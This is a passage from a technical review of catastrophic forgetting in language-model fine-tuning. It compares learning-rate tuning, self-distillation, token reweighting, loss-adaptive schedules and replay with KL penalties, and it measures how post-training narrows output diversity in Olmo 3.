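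| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 9.3 / 33.0 | 12.1 / −0.6 | 12.0 / 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 22.6 / 25.9 | 18.2 / 1.6 | 21.4 / 2.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | 4.3 / 24.0 | 6.2 / 2.7 | 8.7 / 0.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 26.3 / 20.8 | 24.6 / 3.9 | 21.6 / 0.3 |

The two SFT columns use the same training text and differ only in learning rate and batch size, so off-policy text alone isn't enough to cause severe forgetting. GRPO still has an advantage, especially with the smaller model, but it is a few points rather than twenty or thirty.

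Chen and colleagues found that a lower learning rate left SFT short of its target score. Joshi and colleagues also cut the batch size from 128 to 16 or 32, which gives the model at least four times as many steps, and this may be why their runs caught up. One puzzling result in Chen's study was that a 1-billion-parameter Llama model lost 34.6 points after training on its own answers. Chen's script used a learning rate of 0.0001 for SFT on that model. If this run used the same high rate, the rate may have caused much of the loss.

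Settings mattered just as much when the model learned chemistry and then tool use. With SFT at a learning rate of 0.00005 in both stages, the model reached the good tool-use score mentioned earlier but forgot its chemistry. Joshi and colleagues then changed only the tool-use stage, lowering the learning rate to 0.00001 and the batch size from 32 to 16. The model learned tool use and kept its chemistry and general abilities essentially as well as it did with SDFT. In the run with the higher learning rate, forgetting began early in the tool-use stage, so stopping sooner would not have prevented it. That fits poorly with the idea that forgetting comes from repeating the same texts too many times.

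### Two rules for choosing a model

Joshi and colleagues propose choosing settings by two quantities. The gain G is the model's accuracy on the new task after fine-tuning minus its accuracy before. The retention R is the same difference for the average of the old abilities, so it is negative when the model forgets. One rule picks the settings with the largest sum:

maximise G + R

The other sets a forgetting budget ε and picks the largest gain within it:

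maximise G, subject to −R ≤ ε

As an invented example, suppose a model starts at 40% on the new task and 65% on old ones, and a developer trains three versions of it.

| Learning rate | New task | Old tasks | G | R | G + R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 58 | 64 | 18 | −1 | 17 |
| Medium | 66 | 61 | 26 | −4 | 22 |
| High | 68 | 52 | 28 | −13 | 15 |

A developer who looks only at the new task will choose the high rate, which gains 2 points over the medium rate and loses 9 points of old ability. Adding the changes in new-task performance and old ability favours the medium rate. If the developer sets a limit of 2 points on the loss of old ability, only the low rate qualifies. A limit of 5 points also admits the medium rate, which would be chosen for its better performance on the new task.

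Each rule favors some results over others. With nine old abilities, a 9-point loss in one lowers the sum by only 1 point, and a gain in another can offset it. The SFT settings selected for chemistry using the sum show an average drop of 1.4 points, but the model's score for following instructions fell from 73.3 to 64.2 while its coding score rose from 60.1 to 65.9. Someone building a chat assistant might reasonably reject those settings.

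### SFT against SDFT after tuning both

SDFT trains the model on its own answers. When Joshi and colleagues used the sum to choose settings for both SFT and SDFT, SFT nearly matched SDFT on two of the three tasks.

| New task | SFT (gain / drop) | SDFT (gain / drop) |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 / 1.4 | 37.0 / 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 / 2.8 | 28.5 / 2.1 |
| Bar exam | 23.3 / 9.9 | 26.7 / 5.4 |

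The bar exam is an exception. When forgetting was limited to 3 points, SFT gained only 7.3 points on the exam, while SDFT gained 18.5. At the settings in the table, SFT lowered the model's mathematics score by about 19 points, compared with about 2 for SDFT. The pattern was similar in a 14-billion-parameter model, so on-policy training still seems to help when a task is hard to learn with gentle training settings.

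The bar exam set is also the smallest of the three. Two passes over it in batches of 16 give fewer than 200 steps, so the model may need a high learning rate to learn much. If so, a small dataset could cause forgetting indirectly, by leading the developer to raise the learning rate. Three tasks are too few to test this, and the bar exam differs from the other two in many other ways.

SDFT also tolerates a wider range of settings than SFT. On all three tasks, the range of learning rates between the point where the model lost more than 2 points and the point where it lost more than 12 was wider with SDFT, and losses beyond that range were smaller. A developer who can't test old abilities might therefore prefer SDFT. But it can still cause forgetting if the developer chooses settings based only on the new task. On the bar exam, doing so added 0.1 points of gain and 3.1 points of forgetting.

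### Why smaller steps do less damage

Lin, Wang and colleagues had already argued for small learning rates in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities* (2025). They fine-tuned models on medical calculations from patient notes, and on judging how well a product matches a shopping search. On the medical task, they raised the learning rate from 0.000001 to 0.000005 for three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. Average medical accuracy rose from 53.4% to 55.8%, but the average score on older abilities such as mathematics, coding and following instructions fell from 69.2% to 38.1%.

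The learning rate that did so much damage here is half the lower rate in Joshi's tool-use experiment. But Lin and colleagues trained for up to 20 passes, or about 12,600 steps, compared with about 500 steps in Joshi's run. A developer therefore can't assume that a rate reported as safe in one paper will be safe in their own training run.

*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) found that higher learning rates caused more forgetting in four models of 1 billion parameters, though every model lost some ability even at low rates. The study compared models at the same loss on the fine-tuning data, to rule out the possibility that models forget less at low rates simply because they have learned less.

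They trace the difference to how each step changes a model's internal representations. Doubling the size of a step roughly doubles how far the representations move, but reduces the loss by less than twice as much. Suppose a small step moves them by 1 unit and cuts the loss by 0.10, while a step twice as large moves them by 2 units and cuts the loss by 0.15. To cut the loss by 0.30, the model needs either three small steps, which move the representations 3 units in total, or two large ones, which move them 4.

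Lin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from theory. They derive an upper bound on forgetting, measured as the rise in loss on old data:

forgetting ≤ k₁Δ + k₂Δ²λ

Here Δ is the improvement the developer wants on the new task, λ is the size of each step in the model's predictions, and k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the model and the data. With invented values of k₁ = 0.1, k₂ = 1 and Δ = 2, the bound is 2.2 when λ is 0.5 and 0.4 when λ is 0.05. It can't fall below 0.2 however small the steps are, because the first term doesn't depend on λ. The bound supports the experiments but doesn't predict their results, because an upper bound only limits the worst case and the proof uses a simplified model of fine-tuning.

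A second result is that the largest learning rate that keeps forgetting within a fixed tolerance is proportional to 1/√s, where s is the average number of tokens per example to which the model assigns low probability. Quadrupling s therefore halves that learning rate. This agrees with the shopping experiment, where the models tolerated a higher learning rate when they trained only on short labels than when they also trained on written reasoning.

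The theory also helps to reconcile this view with the view that off-policy text causes forgetting. Text unlike the model's own contains more unlikely tokens, so the range of learning rates that keeps forgetting low is narrower. A developer who stays within that range may see little forgetting from either kind of text.

### Giving less weight to difficult tokens

The same theory led Lin and colleagues to token-adaptive loss reweighting (TALR), which multiplies each token's loss by a weight based on the probability p that the model currently gives it:

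w = p^(1/τ)

With τ at 0.5, a token with probability 0.9 gets a weight of 0.81 and a token with probability 0.1 gets 0.01. As the model learns a difficult token, its probability rises, and so does its weight. No weight may fall below 0.01, so every token still contributes to training. TALR sets τ for each batch to the median of the examples' average losses. Fixing τ at 1 instead, which weights each token by its probability, lowered one model's medical accuracy from 58.3% to 21.7%.

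At the higher learning rate, TALR raised the average score on old abilities from 38.1% to 50.2% and lowered medical accuracy from 55.8% to 54.2%. But ordinary SFT at the lower rate scored 69.2% on old abilities with almost the same medical accuracy, so lowering the rate helped far more than reweighting the tokens. None of the tested methods removed the trade-off completely.

Small learning rates can also limit how well a model learns the new task. In Lin's study, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored about 5 points lower on the medical task at the small rate than at a larger one. An even smaller rate hindered another model that was learning mathematics.

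The shortfall is much larger when a model has to learn new facts. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) taught models the biographies of 200 invented authors. For the small-rate runs, they used the largest learning rate that kept average forgetting under 2 points on validation tests, a rule similar to Joshi's budget rule. The table shows accuracy on the new facts and the average change on four older tests.

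| Method | Qwen3-4B (new / change in old) | Llama-3-8B (new / change in old) |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 53.5 / 0 | 52.8 / 0 |
| SFT | 83.5 / −9.6 | 83.3 / −9.0 |
| SFT, small rate | 65.8 / −1.5 | 69.5 / −1.4 |
| TALR | 62.5 / −2.5 | 63.3 / −4.8 |
| FINCH | 83.3 / +0.1 | 84.3 / −1.2 |

At the small learning rate, the Qwen model's accuracy on the new facts rose less than half as much as with ordinary SFT. TALR did no better, probably because the unlikely tokens it gives less weight are the names and facts that the model needs to learn.

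FINCH, the method that Prashant and colleagues propose, keeps the ordinary SFT loss and changes only the learning rate during training:

learning rate = base rate / √(recent average loss)

The model trains at half the base learning rate when the loss is 4 and at the full rate when the loss has fallen to 1. The steps are therefore smaller early on, when the loss is highest. The results suggest that the timing of large steps matters as well as their size, and that models can learn new facts from ordinary off-policy text with little forgetting. Prashant and colleagues tested models of up to 8 billion parameters, so their results don't show whether the schedule works as well on larger ones.

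### The cost of tuning for retention

The main practical objection to Joshi's advice is that it requires tests of old abilities and many more training runs. Joshi's full search covered 21 combinations of settings for SFT and twice as many for SDFT, which has an additional setting for how fast the teacher's weights follow the student's. Joshi estimates that training with SDFT takes about 1.9 times as much compute as SFT.

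Losses in different abilities tended to occur together, so a developer may not need to test all nine. The researchers used the chemistry runs to find three tests that could stand in for the full set: general knowledge, mathematics and refusing harmful requests. On the other two tasks, using these three tests led to exactly the same settings as using all nine, for both SFT and SDFT.

The other shortcut is a binary search. The developer starts with the smallest batch size and a middling learning rate, then tries lower rates if the model has lost more than 2 points and higher rates if it has not. This required testing 4 combinations per task instead of 21. It found the best settings for chemistry and tool use, but its settings for the bar exam scored 2.7 points lower on the sum than the best ones.

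A developer still can't protect an ability that nobody has thought to test, such as the multilingual robustness that one large Qwen model lost after legal training. Joshi and colleagues looked for warning signs in the training run, including the change in the weights and the loss on the new task, but found none that separated harmful settings from safe ones. They do not report trying the KL divergence on new-task prompts, which *RL's Razor* found was the best predictor of forgetting.

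### Comparisons under one fixed recipe

Many studies compare remedies while holding the training settings fixed. For example, *iSDFT* (2026), which proposes a variant of SDFT, uses the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes over the data for every method. Joshi and colleagues point out that Luo's study of forgetting across five tasks also used fixed settings.

Comparing methods at the same settings can be unfair because different methods need different settings. Lin and colleagues trained LoRA adapters at the same low learning rates as full models, and the adapters reached only 18.1% and 26.6% on the medical task. Prashant and colleagues tried learning rates of 0.0002 and above for LoRA, and it learned their new facts almost as well as full fine-tuning did. The tasks differ, but Lin's adapters probably learned so little because their learning rates were far too low.

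Comparisons of training data have the same problem. Suppose a developer's original references contain 16 unlikely tokens each, and rewriting them in the model's own style reduces this to 4. By Lin's formula, this doubles the safe learning rate, for example from 0.00001 to 0.00002. A comparison at 0.000015 would then suggest that rewriting prevents forgetting, while a comparison at 0.000008 might show no difference. The rewritten text is safer, but the developer could have avoided most of the harm by lowering the learning rate.

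Adding more data also adds training steps, which may account for some of the benefit van der Lee and colleagues found from pseudo-labelling. To find out how much the data itself contributes, researchers would need to tune the learning rate, batch size and number of steps separately for each dataset, then compare the largest gains achieved under the same limit on forgetting.

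## The view that old predictions must be held in place, by replay or self-generated text

A low learning rate slows the drift of a model's old predictions, but the ordinary SFT loss does not pull them back once they have moved. Marek and colleagues think this lack of correction is the main reason models forget. They define forgetting as a change in a model's outputs on its earlier data, so they propose penalising such changes during fine-tuning. They say this remedy is limited when a model has no spare capacity, because the model then has to overwrite old material to store anything new.

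### Penalising changes to old predictions

Their loss has two parts:

L_total = L_new + λ L_replay

L_new is the usual next-token loss on the new task. L_replay is a loss on old text, or on text that stands in for it, and λ sets its weight. For L_replay, Marek and colleagues tried both the same next-token loss and the KL divergence from the original model's next-token probabilities to the current model's, at each position in the replay text.

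With the KL version, the correction to each logit is the original probability minus the current one. Suppose the replay text includes the earlier prompt with four acceptable wordings, and the original model gave them probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The penalty has no effect while the model keeps those probabilities. If the new task pushes them to 0.01, 0.01, 0.97 and 0.01, the penalty corrects the logits by +0.39, +0.29, −0.77 and +0.09, multiplied by λ.

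Most developers of open models do not release their pretraining data, but a language model can write text that resembles it. Let π be the original model, θ the model in training and x a text that π has written. Then

KL(π‖θ) = E[log π(x) − log θ(x)] = constant + E[−log θ(x)]

where E is the average over such texts. Training cannot change log π(x), because it does not depend on the new weights. What remains is the next-token loss on the sampled text. Ordinary next-token training on the model's own samples therefore reduces the KL divergence on average, although nobody computes it.

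While the model still makes its original predictions, the corrections from its own samples cancel out on average, but a single sample can still change it a lot. In the example, sampling one D raises D's logit by 0.9 and lowers A's by 0.4. The KL penalty is less noisy because it uses all the probabilities at once, but the developer has to run a second copy of the model or store its outputs.

The equation holds only for text that the original model wrote. If the text comes from another source that uses the four wordings in different proportions, next-token training moves the model towards those proportions. The KL penalty, applied to the same text, still keeps the model close to its original proportions.

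### From three-digit sums to Verilog

Marek and colleagues first trained a model with 2 million parameters on four tasks in turn: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and addition modulo 1,000, which keeps only the last three digits of a sum. With ordinary training, the model lost each task as it learned the next. In a second run, they froze a copy of the model before each new task and used it to generate examples of the earlier tasks, which they mixed into the training data. With these examples and no stored ones, the model forgot none of the earlier tasks.

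General text is harder to imitate than sums, so for a more realistic test they pretrained a 205-million-parameter model on 30 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematical text. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model the mathematics but made it forget the web text. The model forgot least with the KL penalty, whether the replay text was real or the model's own, and next-token replay worked almost as well. With LoRA, the model learned less and forgot more than with full fine-tuning, but every method used a learning rate of 0.00001, which is probably too low for LoRA.

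The largest experiment taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, from about 200,000 examples. This model normally answers users, so to get text like its pretraining data instead, the researchers gave it only the start token, the marker that precedes a text in pretraining. Its output included the title of a medical trial, an essay on Cinderella and some Python code. The researchers also tried text from the open OLMo 3 collection as a substitute for Llama's unpublished pretraining data.

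With either kind of text, the KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge. Next-token training on the OLMo text caused more forgetting than no replay. Marek and colleagues suggest that next-token training required the model to learn a second unfamiliar distribution on top of Verilog, whereas the penalty only required its predictions on that text to stay the same. Outside text can therefore be harmless in training if the model isn't trained to predict it.

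All three tests were multiple-choice, a format that Joshi and colleagues found misses most of the damage from fine-tuning. *InstructReplay* (2026) taught models new facts and then used IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions. It kept the KL penalty the same and changed only the text it was applied to. The penalty barely helped when applied to answers from the new task. IFEval scores still fell by 43 points, and responses shrank to a fifth of their original length. Applying the penalty to text sampled from a bare start token recovered about two thirds of the IFEval loss, and applying it to the model's own answers to general instructions recovered almost all of it. The gain on the new facts stayed between 14.0 and 15.7 points throughout.

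Prompting a model with only a start token mostly produces pretraining-style text, which gives the model little practice at answering users. Replay text should therefore exercise the abilities a developer wants to keep. *Replay on Demand* (2026), which proposes a way to choose replay examples during training, gives the same warning about knowledge missing from the pool of old text. However, in *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026), questions and answers that a model generated for a chosen list of tasks also reduced its forgetting of abilities outside the list.

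### How much old text is enough

Real pretraining text works even in very small amounts. In one of Bethune and colleagues' runs with 1% pretraining text, the model had seen only about 600,000 tokens of that text when it reached its best loss on unseen new-task text, after about 1,800 steps. Mix-review, by contrast, started with four times as much old text as new.

They fitted a formula to 1,500 fine-tuning runs in 12 subject areas, which predicts the loss on pretraining text after fine-tuning:

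L_after = L_before + A·D^β / ((1 + Bp)N)^α + E

Here D is the number of unique new-task tokens, N is the number of parameters, and p is the share of pretraining text in the mix. The other letters are constants for each subject. The formula's average error is about 0.5%.

With the published constants, raising p from 0 to 1% divides the middle term by about 2 for Wikipedia, 4 for scientific papers and 28 for mathematics problems. Replay helps most when the new text is least like the old. The last term, E, is about 0.05 in every subject and does not shrink with replay. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to their fine-tuning learning rate, which was higher than the rate at the end of pretraining. This part of the forgetting would occur even if the model trained only on old text, so removing it would require better training settings.

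A model can also overfit its replay data if the store of old text is small. When the researchers limited the smallest model's store to between 32,000 and 3.2 million pretraining tokens, even the smallest store was enough for short fine-tuning runs. In long runs, the model saw the same passages so often that it overfitted them, and its loss on other pretraining text rose.

### Models with no room left

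Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter. By those estimates, a model with 6 million parameters could store 1.5 to 3 megabytes. They pretrained models of this size on English text, some on 20 tokens per parameter and others on as many as 17,000, then fine-tuned them on Spanish with the KL penalty.

The model that had seen little English learned Spanish without getting worse at English, but the model that had seen the most English got better at Spanish only by getting worse at English, and λ only set the balance between the two. Under a strong penalty, small or heavily trained models failed to reach the target loss on Spanish within 100 passes over the data.

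Among models with the same pretraining loss, larger ones forgot less. But in a separate experiment with mathematical text, adding replay reduced forgetting much more than increasing the model's size did. The link between size and forgetting may also be hard to see outside such controlled comparisons. When Thede and colleagues compared published models, they found that smaller ones forgot more only for certain abilities, such as citing sources correctly.

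Long pretraining can also make larger models perform worse after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned successive versions of OLMo-1B, a model with a billion parameters. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better before fine-tuning than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, but after instruction tuning it was up to 3% worse at following instructions and about 2% worse on standard tests. The researchers call this catastrophic overtraining, and did not find it in a 7-billion-parameter model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 3,000 for OLMo-1B.

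They attribute the harm from overtraining to fragility rather than lack of space. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the weights of small models, those with longer pretraining got worse by more. Noise contains nothing to learn, so the decline cannot come from new material displacing the old. But a nearly full model might be more fragile if it has fewer unimportant weights to absorb the noise.

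Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, provide a better test. For small changes to the weights, they approximate forgetting as

forgetting ≈ ½ × distance² × curvature

where distance is how far the weights move, and curvature is how sharply the loss on old text bends upward in that direction. Moving twice as far causes four times as much forgetting, while halving the curvature halves it. They therefore pretrained models with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for weights whose loss stays low even after a small, damaging change.

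When two 60-million-parameter models were fine-tuned on code to the same loss, the loss on pretraining text rose by 0.5 for the model with ordinary pretraining and by 0.1 for the one pretrained with SAM. SAM also reduced forgetting among models that had the same pretraining loss before fine-tuning. If pretraining loss indicates how much a model has stored, these models had stored the same amount, so capacity can't explain the difference in forgetting. For a 1-billion-parameter model, using SAM only in a late stage of pretraining reduced forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on mathematics.

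Rofin and colleagues attribute the fragility to the way developers lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, sharpness stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply once the rate began to fall. Versions of the model from after that point also forgot much more when fine-tuned. Rofin and colleagues concede that this is a correlation. The falling learning rate is also not the full explanation, because Springer's small models all ended pretraining at a learning rate of zero, yet those pretrained for longer were more fragile.

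A shortage of capacity is therefore well established only in very small models. Most of Marek's experiments used models with at most 46 million parameters, and the researchers inferred capacity from size and loss rather than measuring what a model had stored. Fragility seems at least as likely an explanation in larger models.

### Replay at high learning rates

Replay also changes the case for low learning rates. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned their small English models on Spanish at different rates, always stopping at the same loss. Lower rates caused less forgetting, but the benefit shrank as the rate fell. At very low rates, halving the rate doubled the number of training steps and preserved no more English.

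With replay, a model could train at a high learning rate and reach the target much sooner without the usual forgetting. The researchers put Spanish and replay sequences in the same batch and computed a single next-token loss, which added little computation. A high rate changes the weights a lot at each step, but the loss on the replayed text penalises changes that worsen old predictions, whereas a low rate shrinks every change, including the useful ones.

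This gives developers an alternative to the searches that Joshi and colleagues recommend. It may suit tasks like the bar exam, which their model learned poorly under gentle settings, but nobody has yet shown that it works on such tasks. The Spanish experiment used models with 6 million parameters, and its measure of forgetting was loss on English text, not an ability that a user would notice.

### Replaying earlier tasks

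In *LAMOL*, Sun, Ho and Lee (2019) had a language model generate its own replay data. They trained the smallest version of GPT-2 both to answer each task's questions and to write whole examples of the task after a special token. Before each new task, they had the model write examples of the earlier ones and added these to the training data.

They tested this on three tasks: judging the sentiment of a sentence, identifying who did what to whom, and tracking what a user wants in a conversation. After learning all three in sequence, a model with ordinary fine-tuning averaged 39.3. Adding generated examples equal to 5% of each new dataset raised the average to 74.9, and 20% raised it to 79.7. The same amount of real old data gave 81.0, and training on all three tasks at once gave 81.5.

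Over a long sequence of tasks, examples of the early tasks also become rarer, because each round of replay imitates the data from the round before. If generated examples make up 1% of the training data, the first task's share is about 1% during the second task but only about 0.01% during the third. Sun and colleagues gave each task its own start token so that they could divide the generated examples evenly among the earlier tasks.

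Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, keep the old prompts but replace the answers. After each task, the current model answers prompts from all the earlier tasks. A program scores the answers by each task's measure, and the best ones are added to the next task's data for ordinary SFT.

They tested the method on TRACE, a sequence of eight tasks that includes classifying opinions in Chinese, summarising council meetings and completing Python code. Each task had 5,000 training examples, so with a 1% budget the replay set held 50 answers, shared among all the earlier tasks. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Plain replay uses the original reference answers. The last column gives the average change in earlier tasks' scores from the end of training on each task to the end of the sequence.

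| Method | Budget | Average final score | Change on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | None | 55.02 | −13.93 |
| Plain replay | 1% | 62.57 | −4.27 |
| On-Policy Replay | 1% | 65.45 | −2.29 |
| Plain replay | 10% | 66.08 | −1.37 |
| On-Policy Replay | 10% | 65.92 | −0.65 |

With 1% of the old data, replaying the model's own answers clearly works better than replaying the reference answers. With 10%, the model still forgets more when it replays the reference answers, but its final score is slightly higher, so it must have learned the tasks slightly better initially. A developer who can keep 10% of the old data has little to gain from regenerating the answers.

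SDFT, the self-distillation method, lost only 1.00 point on earlier tasks but finished at 61.23, mainly because it scored 27.78 on meeting summaries, compared with 59.74 for plain replay. Its low forgetting is partly due to having learned less in the first place. All the methods used the same learning rate and batch size, so SDFT might have done better with settings tuned for it.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues also tried replaying the model's lowest-scoring answers. With a 10% budget, the loss on earlier tasks grew to 3.47 points, more than with plain replay. Self-written answers therefore also have to be good. But On-Policy Replay also uses different prompts from plain replay, because it keeps those the model answers well. Pairing the same prompts with the original references would show how much of the benefit comes from the model's own wording.

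Drayson (2026), *Jupiter-N Technical Report*, describes a 120-billion-parameter model tuned with this kind of replay. The unmodified base model wrote 22% of the training examples. Tuning raised the model's score on a Welsh version of a science test from 54% to 72%, and its score on tasks in a computer terminal from 43.6% to 52.7%. The model did as well as before on school mathematics and on following instructions. But Drayson also used LoRA and a low learning rate, and reports no 120-billion-parameter run without replay, so the result doesn't show how much the replay contributed.

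### Old text and more task text

Replay and semi-supervised learning can both use machine-made examples. Replay examples stand in for old data and train the model to keep its earlier predictions, whereas pseudo-labelling and augmentation add examples of the new task. For instance, a football report is task data if a developer extracts the match statistics and trains the model to turn them back into the report, but it is replay if the model trains on it as plain text, as it did in pretraining.

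Adding task data may even increase forgetting. Bethune's formula has D, the amount of new-task text, in the numerator, and with the published constants, ten times as much text doubles the middle term for scientific papers and triples it for old books. Bethune and colleagues explain that with more data, a model takes more steps to reach its best loss on the new task, and so drifts further from its starting point. Their added text was real and varied, and they stopped each run before overfitting. This is strong evidence that a larger dataset does not by itself protect old abilities, at least when the model trains for as long as the new data keep helping.

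*Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting* (2025) reports that having the original model write extra answers to the new task's prompts works poorly, because the reference answer and the original model's answer then train the model toward different answers to the same prompt. Text that the original model generates without a prompt avoids this conflict. *InstructReplay* reports similarly poor results from applying its penalty to answers from the new task.

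Old text can, however, partly substitute for extra task data. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, trained 150-million-parameter models on 4 million tokens of a new subject mixed with general web text. The best mix lowered the loss on unseen text from the new subject as much as using 1.87 times as many examples would have for instruction following, 1.49 times for mathematics and 1.09 times for code. With 8-billion-parameter Llama models, replay improved web navigation by up to 4.5% and question answering in Basque by 2%. A developer with a small dataset may therefore get better results on the new task, as well as less forgetting, by adding unrelated text.

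## Is narrower output a sign of forgetting?

Van der Lee and colleagues inferred forgetting partly from their models' small vocabulary. Li and colleagues argue explicitly that a model's ability to give varied answers indicates how much knowledge it has retained. If that is right, a developer could check for forgetting by sampling a few answers to the same prompt. But a model may also stop giving an answer because it was wrong, or because training made another answer more likely.

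### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tracked how the variety of a model's answers changed between stages of training. They used Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released copies from every stage. They had 13 of these copies answer each prompt 16 times, on 15 tasks that included mathematics, programming, summaries, stories and questions about contested values, and measured the diversity of the answers in four ways.

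Their main measure was semantic diversity. A separate model turns each answer into a list of numbers, e, that represents its meaning, and the researchers compare the lists in pairs:

D = 1 − average of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)

D is 0 if all the answers mean the same thing and close to 1 if they are unrelated.

Olmo 3 includes several lines of models. Think models reason at length before they answer, and their SFT data consisted of about 2.3 million examples generated by the teacher models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct models answer directly, and their SFT data consisted of about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. Both lines then went through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, followed by reinforcement learning. RL-Zero models skipped SFT and DPO. The table shows how much semantic diversity changed at each stage, as a percentage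 of the pretrained model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | | | −7 | 93% |

Diversity fell by 62% after training on 2.3 million examples, so a shortage of examples is unlikely to explain the loss. Karouzos and colleagues believe the Think data narrowed the model's output because two similar teachers had written all the answers. Their comparison with the Instruct data does not isolate the number of teachers, since the Instruct data also left out the reasoning and added examples of calling software tools. Broader data did not prevent the eventual loss either, as both lines finished with about a third of their original diversity.

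RL-Zero kept nearly all of its variety but learned much less. Its models answered 50% to 61% of school mathematics problems correctly on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the pretrained model and 93% for Think.

Olmo 3 Instruct started from the Think model after its SFT, rather than directly from the pretrained model. The Think model had lost 62% of its diversity by then, and further SFT on the broader data reduced the loss to 38%. The recovery was very uneven. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, diversity fell from 0.353 to 0.119 and then rose to 0.327. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, it fell from 0.411 to 0.109 and then barely changed, reaching 0.112.

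Some of the recovered variety was useful, since diversity among correct answers to algebra problems fell from 0.119 to 0.051 and then rose to 0.110. The narrowing was reversible, but the old variety may not have survived in the weights, because 2.2 million new examples could have taught the model many new ways to answer.

Another possibility is that long reasoning leads the Think models to the same answer every time. The researchers tested this by making the models skip their reasoning. They report that variety did not return on any task, but their own figures for summaries contradict this. When the final Think model summarised Reddit posts without reasoning, diversity rose from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the pretrained model's 0.353. The summaries also got worse, beating human-written references 12.5% of the time, down from 38.2%. On the other tasks, the evidence suggests that the narrowing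 is in the weights.

### More words, fewer meanings

Karouzos and colleagues also measured lexical diversity, by counting the different words and short phrases in the 16 answers. Longer texts repeat more words, so the measure corrects for length:

EAD = U / (V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)ᵀ])

U is the number of different items in the answers, T is the total number of items, and V is the size of the vocabulary. The denominator is the number of different items expected from T random draws. With a vocabulary of 10 words, a five-word text with three different words scores 0.73, while a twenty-word text with three different words scores 0.34.

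| Task | Lexical, pretrained | Lexical, Think | Semantic, pretrained | Semantic, Think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.540 | 0.199 |
| Contested values | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.408 | 0.091 |
| General requests | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.335 | 0.173 |
| One-sentence news summaries | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.451 | 0.092 |
| School mathematics | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.172 | 0.051 |

The Think model's stories became much more alike in meaning, even though their lexical diversity score was more than three times the pretrained model's (0.80 compared with 0.23). A developer who measured only word variety would miss this narrowing. Some of the increase in lexical diversity probably comes from the pretrained model repeating itself. At a higher sampling temperature, which makes word choice more random, the pretrained model's score for stories rose to 0.36, still far below 0.80. On mathematics, diversity of both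 wording and meaning fell.

Semantic diversity can miss disagreement, because two answers about the same subject may get similar lists of numbers even if they contradict each other. The researchers therefore used another model to judge whether one answer implied or contradicted another. A score of 0 means the answers imply each other, 1 is neutral, and anything higher means contradictions outnumber agreements. For questions about contested values, the score fell only from 1.09 to 1.04, although semantic diversity fell by 78%. The Think model apparently still contradicts itself from one answer to the next, but the researchers could not tell whether it was expressing different points of view or was just incoherent.

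### Wrong answers and missing right ones

If a pretrained model gives six different answers to a sum and five are wrong, a developer wants five of them to disappear. Karouzos and colleagues separated this from unwanted narrowing on six tasks with answers that a program can check. They computed diversity for all answers and again for correct answers only. The share of the loss that remains after wrong answers are out of the picture is

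share = (fall in diversity among correct answers) / (fall in diversity among all answers)

The paper reports that narrowing among correct answers made up 83.4% of the loss of diversity on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, compared with 38% on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, and less than 10% on HumanEval. The paper's average scores give different shares. For the Think model on MBPP, diversity fell from 0.291 to 0.089 among all answers and from 0.196 to 0.064 among correct ones, so the share is 0.132/0.202, or 65%. For the Instruct model it is 62%, which leaves 38% for the removal of wrong answers, so the paper may have swapped the two shares for MBPP. The same calculation gives 91% to 95% for IFEval. On either set of figures, most of the narrowing on IFEval was among answers that met the instructions.

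Diversity among correct answers can be measured only on problems the model solves at least twice, so the pretrained model's figure comes mostly from easier problems. On HumanEval, the model solved only 14% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts, so the low share for that task isn't very reliable.

Narrowing among correct answers can have a practical drawback even when each answer is good. Developers sometimes sample many answers to a mathematics problem and keep the most common one. This raised the pretrained model's accuracy on school mathematics from 56.0% to 80.4%, but the Think model's only from 93.0% to 93.4%, since its 16 answers were nearly identical. Think is still much better for a user who wants one correct answer. Stories are a harder case because the Think model's were better but much less varied. Another language model rated them above the pretrained model's in 97% of comparisons.

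The same experiment can test for forgetting directly. If the tuned model has forgotten how to solve some problems, it should fail on them however often it tries. The table compares the pretrained model with the final Instruct model.

| Test | Semantic diversity (before / after) | Solved at least once in 16 attempts, % (before / after) |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 0.172 / 0.078 | 94.8 / 95.2 |
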